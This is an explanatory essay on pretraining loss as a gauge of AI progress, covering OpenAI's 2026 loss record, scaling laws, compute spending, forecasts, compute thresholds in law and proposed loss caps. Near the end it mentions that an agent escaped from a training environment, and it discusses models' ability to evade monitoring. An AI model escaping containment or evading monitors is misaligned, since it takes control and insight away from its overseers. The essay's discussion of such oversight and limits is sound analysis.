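OpenAI released such figures in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. He therefore proposed loss as a measure developers could compare. The figures are for base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. OpenAI tests them on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of the training data. Because the code is private, a model can't do well by memorising it from the web. The notes in *GPT 4.5* quote OpenAI staff calling the internal codebase their best held-out test and joking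 that "a model is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code).

The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). A loss of 0.91 is equivalent to giving the right token a probability of 40% every time, and a loss of 0.76 to 47%.

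A seven-point gain sounds small for the distance between GPT-4 and a model that does new mathematics. By the 2020 compute law it is large. With the exponent of 0.050, the extra compute needed is

(0.91 / 0.76)^(1/0.050) = (0.91 / 0.76)^20 ≈ 37 times

The figure is only an illustration. OpenAI measured the 2020 exponent on web pages, not code, and with a different tokeniser. The law also has no floor on the loss. With a floor, the same fall in loss would take more compute. Better data and algorithms would reduce the compute needed.

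Better data can improve a model greatly. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined each year's public training methods from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public datasets. At 10^19 operations, a very small budget, the newer data gave the same improvement as 12 times more compute, while the newer models and training methods gave the same improvement as 3.7 times more. They compared scores on ten fairly easy tests, since losses aren't comparable between models trained on different text.

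Raschka read OpenAI's record as proof that pretraining had never reached a plateau, but he wished that OpenAI had plotted the loss against training compute instead of time. The chart therefore shows that pretraining kept improving, but not how much of the improvement came from scale. At Anthropic, the scale of a single run seems to have mattered less than outsiders assumed. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, a lead author on the 2020 paper, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations each, many of them far less. That limit is about 320 times GPT-3's training compute.

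The same chart partly supports the view that pretraining had stalled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. GPT-4.5 was the exception, but its loss of 0.876 was only a modest improvement. The 2020 exponent predicts about 0.81 for ten times GPT-4's compute. A floor under the loss could explain the gap, and Chen may have been comparing GPT-4.5 with an internal forecast that included one. Pretraining did stall at OpenAI, but the stall ended in 2026, which is evidence against a lasting limit.

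### The break in 2026

For METR, a group that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the record, which covers 13 models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines, which meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times faster. The fit leaves out OpenAI's unreleased model, which had reached a loss of 0.732. The acceleration is between fourfold and tenfold, depending on how one fits the earlier trend.

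The 2020 exponent can be used to convert these rates into growth in compute. Starting from a loss of 0.9, a fall of 0.022 corresponds to 1.6 times more compute, and a fall of 0.156 to about 45 times more. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, so OpenAI's loss fell more slowly than the law predicts for three years, and then much faster. Over the whole period since GPT-4, the fall is equivalent to 37 times more compute, whereas fivefold annual growth would have multiplied compute several hundred times. Only the timing of the fall, not its long-run pace, needs a special explanation.

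A delayed scale-up would produce this pattern. OpenAI's large runs may have failed, or it may have preferred small base models that were cheap to serve while it worked on reasoning. In either case, the gains from several years of new chips, data and methods would arrive together once it returned to large pretraining runs. GPT-4.5 fits this account, since it was large and expensive and had a lower loss than models released around the same time. To confirm the account, OpenAI would have to publish the compute used to train each model.

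Another possible explanation is that AI systems have begun to speed up the research. The timing fits, since coding agents had become much more capable by then, but timing is weak evidence. The blogger nostalgebraist raises a similar doubt about benchmark scores in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and progress at Anthropic did the same in late 2025. People credit coding agents for Anthropic's acceleration, although nobody credited them for OpenAI's. The later acceleration may be the same change reaching a second company, and a catch-up like that is easy to mistake for a general acceleration.

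OpenAI may also have put more code into its training data, which would improve the figure more than the model in general, because OpenAI tests the loss on code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some evidence against this. He studied open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and measured their loss on web text, code and miscellaneous documents, all newer than the models' training data. The three losses moved closely together, but he couldn't test OpenAI's models. More code in the training data would also be a real improvement for anyone who wants a model to write code.

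The last possibility is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz reports that this worries the philosopher Toby Ord, but Mowshowitz himself doubts it. OpenAI concedes that the test set is small, but it scores every model on the same text, so chance alone is unlikely to produce a fall of this size. A more specific concern is the change of tokeniser, because GPT-4o's vocabulary was about twice as large as GPT-4's. A larger vocabulary fits the same text into fewer tokens, each of which is harder to predict, so the loss per token goes up. If OpenAI did not correct for this, GPT-4o and the models after it look worse next to GPT-4 than they were. That would explain part of the flat stretch but none of the steep fall after it.

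*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4, includes a loss curve for Anthropic's models. Jared Kaplan, the 2020 paper's lead author, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Anthropic uses its own test data and units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Its loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.225 for an unreleased model that November. The loss fell by about 0.018 a year over the first interval, 0.025 over the second and 0.043 over the third.

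That is an acceleration of less than two and a half times, and much of it depends on models that Anthropic has not released. METR also found the change less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. If AI assistance were the main cause, both companies would probably show a similar acceleration, since both build strong coding agents. A delayed scale-up at OpenAI better explains the difference, perhaps on top of a smaller acceleration at both companies.

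### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan's main evidence that loss misses much of what makes a model capable comes from OpenAI's own record. He set the losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. 机器之心 gives the values:

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
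| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but their scores differed by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Three Claude Sonnet models, versions 3.5 to 3.7, had equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.5. These results don't depend much on Anthropic's version of the index, since Epoch AI gives o3 a score of 147 on the original.

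The cause is reinforcement learning, which leaves the loss of the base model unchanged. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives a lower bound on ability but no upper bound. The table also contains some evidence in favour of pretraining. Of the two models in it that answer without long reasoning, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the one with the lower loss scored 10 points higher.

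Loss and ability also began to improve faster at different times. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures became two to three times faster when reasoning models arrived, during years when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions that recent reinforcement learning has concentrated on. OpenAI's loss began to fall steeply in 2026, but neither Epoch's index nor METR's showed a break in trend at that point.

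In a research note on December 5, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), three METR researchers suggested a reason. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason for longer, and both indices let a model use as many as it needs. Improving this skill can raise scores without lowering the loss. The balance between gains from this skill and gains from lower loss has varied over time across OpenAI's models. The explanation is reasonable, though METR presents it as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note. It requires a coincidence, because gains from longer reasoning would have to have slowed at about the time that progress in pretraining sped up, keeping overall progress steady.

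Ivanov tried to separate the two sources of progress using 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch's index from its release date and its base model's loss, adjusted for differences between tokenisers. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, 52% as fast as the best open-weight models, which improved by 13.3 points a year. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio is 35% to 75%.

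On this estimate, pretraining and everything that comes after it contributed roughly equal shares. The release date stands in for every change that the loss doesn't capture, including better post-training and longer reasoning, so the formula can't separate their effects. When Ivanov restricted the analysis, for instance to models from a single developer, the estimate moved more, though 52% stayed within the margin of error. He is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. OpenAI's early reasoning models suggest that the share from what comes after pretraining can be much larger for a while, since o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o within a year, with almost no change in loss.

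## How the thesis was used to argue for spending, forecasts and safety measures

OpenAI began as a non-profit funded by donations. In March 2019 it announced a "capped-profit" company that could take money from investors, with returns for the first investors capped at 100 times their investment. The cost of compute was a main reason. OpenAI said that the most impressive AI systems used the most computing power, that it had decided to scale faster than it first planned, and that it would need billions of dollars for cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. In July Microsoft invested $1 billion, about 200 times the later estimate of GPT-3's training cost, and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider.

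Both decisions came before the 2020 paper. In public, OpenAI could point to its 2018 trend line and to GPT-2, an early language model whose larger versions did better than its smaller ones. The trend line showed that leading systems were getting expensive, but it did not show that the spending paid off. Amodei put the odds that his hypothesis was right at only 50% that year. But investors did not need good odds, because someone who might earn 100 times their stake comes out ahead on average if the chance of reaching that cap is better than 1%.

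### Shrinking returns and growing budgets

In his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, summed up the company's history by writing that deep learning "got predictably better with scale, and we dedicated increasing resources to it". He made the economic argument in *Three Observations* (February 2025), writing that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it.

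The 2020 compute law supports Altman's claim only if intelligence is defined as the negative logarithm of the loss. Under the law, loss falls as C^−0.050, where C is compute, so its negative logarithm rises linearly with the logarithm of C. Altman did not define intelligence, and he also counted the compute used to run a model, which the 2020 experiments did not cover.

If intelligence grows with the logarithm of spending, each equal step in intelligence costs a fixed multiple of the one before. A step is worth taking only if its value is at least its cost. Suppose each step costs ten times as much as the last, the first costs $1 billion, and every step is worth $20 billion. The first two steps make a profit, but the third costs $100 billion and loses $80 billion. In this example, spending can keep growing exponentially only if the value of each step also grows about tenfold.

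Altman called the value of linearly increasing intelligence "super-exponential" and saw no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop soon. His argument depends entirely on the claim about value, which no scaling experiment has tested. The claim is somewhat plausible, because a program that finishes a day's work unsupervised is worth far more than one that needs checking every ten minutes, even if the two have similar benchmark scores. A program that does research could be worth even more.

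However, a developer does not necessarily earn the value its models create for society. Altman also observed that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. This benefits customers but gives a company little time to earn back the cost of a model before rivals sell an equivalent for a tenth of the price.

OpenAI has continued to raise its spending plans. It told investors in February 2026 to expect a compute bill of about $600 billion, then raised the figure to $856 billion in a July presentation, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). Its projected cash burn had fallen by then but was still $278 billion. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion in compute contracts that OpenAI had signed by mid-November, about three quarters of it with Oracle and Microsoft. The count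 uses the full stated value of contracts, including optional amounts, and most of OpenAI's have no disclosed cancellation terms, so its firm obligation may be much smaller. Anthropic had signed $671.5 billion, of which $441.7 billion was marked non-cancelable.

These contracts pay for answering users' questions as well as for training, so they are a bet on demand as much as on scaling laws. Simple extrapolation has also overestimated what a new model needs. The essay *sam altman wants 7 trillion* assumed that each GPT generation would take 30 times the resources of the last, and calculated that GPT-6 would need 10 gigawatts for six months. OpenAI did not lease a data centre campus of that size until August 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). It released its GPT-6 models within months, too soon to have trained them there.

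Debt makes the timing of revenue more important. Lenders can't use a scaling law to predict that timing, because it relates compute to a model's loss. A company could meet every forecast of that loss and still miss its repayments.

### Turning compute into dates

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, used compute growth to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. In her "biological anchors" report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, she estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 algorithms, and when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it.

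To estimate the amount of compute, she started with the brain, which she took to perform the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second. That comes to about 10^24 operations over the first thirty years of life, or roughly a billion seconds. All the computation in the nervous systems of our evolutionary ancestors comes to about 10^41 operations. She gave most of the weight to estimates in between, which were based on a neural network that does roughly as much computation per second as the brain. She used research on scaling to estimate how many training examples a network of that size would need, then multiplied this by the "horizon", the amount of experience needed to tell whether the model did well, which could be anything from seconds to years.

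To estimate the date, she assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half. She also assumed that spending on a single training run would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of US GDP. On this basis, she estimated an even chance of transformative AI by about 2050.

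On these assumptions, affordable effective compute grows tenfold about every 2.6 years until spending reaches its ceiling. Lengthening the horizon from a second to a year multiplies the compute needed by about 30 million and delays the forecast date by at least 19 years. Even the amount of computation the brain performs is very uncertain. Carey's 2018 median for simulating a brain to age eighteen was equivalent to about 6 × 10^26 operations, 600 times Cotra's figure for a longer period, and a difference of that size shifts the date by about seven years. The date therefore depended much more on the choice of biological comparison and horizon than on the scaling laws.

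In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, objected to comparing AI systems with the brain. He argued that the two use computation so differently that the amount a brain uses is no guide to how much an AI system will need. Cotra could reply that her very wide distribution already allows for this. Her assumption about spending has held up less well. She expected growth to slow after 2025, but Epoch AI still finds training costs rising 3.5-fold a year. In 2022 she moved her median forecast to 2040, partly because models trained on short tasks such as coding might be enough to automate AI research.

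That possibility dominates the newest forecasts from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. In August 2026 the group's model still set a level of effective compute at which AI could replace a company's programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were looking for better ways to set that level, and preferred to use the measured speed-up that AI gives software engineers.

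Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their most important evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. From this they calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In even the most aggressive version of their August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

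Cotra asked when a growing budget would reach a fixed requirement, while the AI Futures Project asks how quickly AI can increase the speed of research. On the project's approach, a modest acceleration now can bring the date much closer. Its methods give fairly similar dates. A straight extrapolation of recent progress gives the second half of 2027, an extrapolation of the speed-up that developers report gives mid-2028, and the full model, restricted to histories that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. These estimates are not independent, because most of them draw on the same recent acceleration at the same company.

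Outsiders also cannot verify the central number. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR would not be surprised by any rate between 1.3 and 3 times the historical one. As a rough check, the loss curve that Anthropic published in December shows that loss fell about twice as fast between April and November 2026 as it had on average over the previous three years. That fits METR's estimate of the acceleration but does not show how much of the acceleration AI caused.

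### Preparing early

OpenAI argued in "AI and Compute" that fast growth in compute made early safety work urgent, and the 2020 scaling laws seemed to strengthen the case. If developers can predict that the next model will be more capable, they can't claim that its dangers surprised them. But while they can predict the loss and some test scores, they can't predict which dangerous abilities will appear or when. When OpenAI published its loss record with milestones marked on it, Yudkowsky commented, as Mowshowitz quotes him, that "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". This uncertainty counts against precise plans tied to a forecast, but it favours preparing early, because a developer who can't tell which model will be dangerous has to be ready before each one.

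Anthropic used the scaling thesis to argue for safety research in "Core Views on AI Safety", its March 2023 strategy statement. Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had all worked on scaling at OpenAI before helping to found the company. According to the statement, members of the founding team developed the scaling laws and then led the training of GPT-3, partly because of those results. Anthropic argued that compute would keep growing, that capability would grow with it, and that nobody yet knew how to make very capable systems behave reliably. It added that some safety problems appear only in large models, so researchers need access to such models to study them.

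Scaling laws give a reason to expect powerful AI soon, but the last step of the argument, that a safety-minded company should help to build it, is contestable. It depends on what the company's rivals would do otherwise and on how much safety research needs the newest models. The conclusion was also convenient for a company about to sell access to its own models.

### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators drew on the same relation between compute and capability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, about 32 times as many as GPT-3 took. The developer must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10^26 operations.

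*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to regulate than data or algorithms. Large training runs need thousands of chips and a lot of power, so they are hard to hide. A government can keep chips from someone more easily than it can an algorithm, which anyone can copy. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Compute can also be measured and verified, so a regulator can apply a threshold before training finishes and there is a model to test.

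The same paper lists improving algorithms and hardware among the limits of the approach. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) shows how serious this limit is. Magic, a small AI company, matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with about 50 times less compute. The run cost about $500,000 and used around half of GPT-3's pretraining compute, which is some 60 times below the EU's line. Magic then spent about $4 million training a model with ten times more compute. That model beat every public open base model on tests of perplexity and was still about six times below the line.

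Post-training also weakens the threshold. The EU's count of cumulative training compute includes reinforcement learning, but an operation used for reinforcement learning can add much more ability than one used for pretraining, as OpenAI's early reasoning models suggest. Developers don't need to make their best models enormous, either. If McCandlish's disclosure covers all of training, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below California's threshold.

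A fixed compute threshold is a poor measure of danger, and it gets worse as training becomes more efficient. Compute is still useful as an easy first filter if regulators revise the threshold and can examine models below it. Sastry and colleagues recommend periodic review, and the AI Act lets the European Commission change the figure and designate smaller models.

### The charge of starting a race

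Critics say that OpenAI and later Anthropic helped cause the rapid scaling they predicted. These critics argue that publishing the laws and then acting on them with GPT-3 and ChatGPT showed competitors that spending more could produce more capable models, and that each rival's response became a reason to scale up further.

This charge is weaker where it concerns publication, because researchers at Baidu had published similar regularities in 2017 and the recipe in the 2020 paper led rivals to waste compute on oversized models. Successful products probably did far more than publication to attract investment. The companies have still come to treat such information as sensitive. Anthropic said its redactions of METR's report removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers", and Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's losses gives competitors a clearer picture of where it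 stands.

Anthropic faces a similar charge about its intentions. According to *claude 3 5 sonnet*, a forum post about the 2024 model of that name, Amodei gave the investor Dustin Moskovitz the impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The post says this was the company's general attitude around 2022 but never a firm public commitment.

In a February 2023 essay on planning for artificial general intelligence, Altman set out OpenAI's position that gradual scaling is safer than waiting. If developers hold back while chips keep improving, unused computing power builds up, and whoever uses it later could suddenly jump far ahead. Steady releases give institutions time to adapt. This argument assumes that the stock of chips would have grown anyway. But much of the demand for AI chips comes from the companies that are scaling, so scaling early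 uses up the existing stock while also funding a larger one. OpenAI's own contracts are among the largest reasons for suppliers to build more.

### A limit set by loss

By late 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had described an AI arms race as his biggest concern. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race and Proposes Industry Slowdown* (2026) reports his view that laboratories want to slow down, but that a laboratory that slows down alone hands control of the technology to those that don't. In the essay that accompanied OpenAI's loss record, he proposed common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross these limits until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026) reports that developers would also agree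 on shared tests and check one another's safety claims.

On November 30, Altman and Brockman endorsed the idea of limits. They wanted the limits to loosen as safety methods improve, and the first one to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not propose a numerical limit, an inspector or a penalty. As a precedent, they cited OpenAI's decision in September to pause training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment. They said the pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage.

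Limiting loss has an obvious advantage over limiting compute. More efficient training lowers the loss without raising the number of operations, so a loss limit would cover a model like Magic's that stays below a compute threshold. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who makes this point, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. Pachocki also considers loss harder to manipulate than benchmarks, and it remains informative after models reach the top of older tests. Kaplan, replying for Anthropic on December 4, called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

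He argued that a limit based on loss would have three drawbacks. Loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning, as the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 had shown. Developers can also change the figure by choosing a different training set-up or test format, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his post, explains. And a cap would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous way to make progress.

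Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of manipulation. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable but have infinite loss, because it would give some tokens a probability of zero. A milder trick would be harder to notice. Making one token in a hundred a million times less likely than it should be would raise a model's loss by about 0.14, nearly the whole gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Larsen et al. think auditors would catch crude cases by reading the training code and briefly retraining the model to recover what its developer had hidden. They are less sure what would count as cheating if a company changed its tokeniser or trained for something other than predicting the next token.

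The incentive to shift towards reinforcement learning is harder to fix, because even an honest developer would respond to it. Pachocki acknowledged that his measure leaves out advances beyond pretraining, and his proposal also refers to "other measurements". But Larsen and his co-authors think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build still better systems without exceeding the cap.

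They also worry that developers would keep finding better training methods while the limit held, and could apply them all at once if somebody broke or relaxed it. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes the same concern to Anthropic. OpenAI's earlier argument against waiting was similar, but concerned chips rather than algorithms. Larsen and colleagues reply that a delay is harmful only if the later jump outweighs the time gained, and that the limit might never be lifted or might be lifted slowly. They support the proposal as it stands, though they prefer other ways of slowing down and would add a limit on algorithmic progress.

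Kaplan did not reject shared limits. He wants laboratories to track overall capability alongside the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also offered to share data with OpenAI and others. These measures would cover reinforcement learning, which loss does not measure. However, they depend on tests that go out of date and on judgements like METR's, for which the most informative evidence was confidential. Rivals would therefore find it harder to check that everyone was keeping to the limit.
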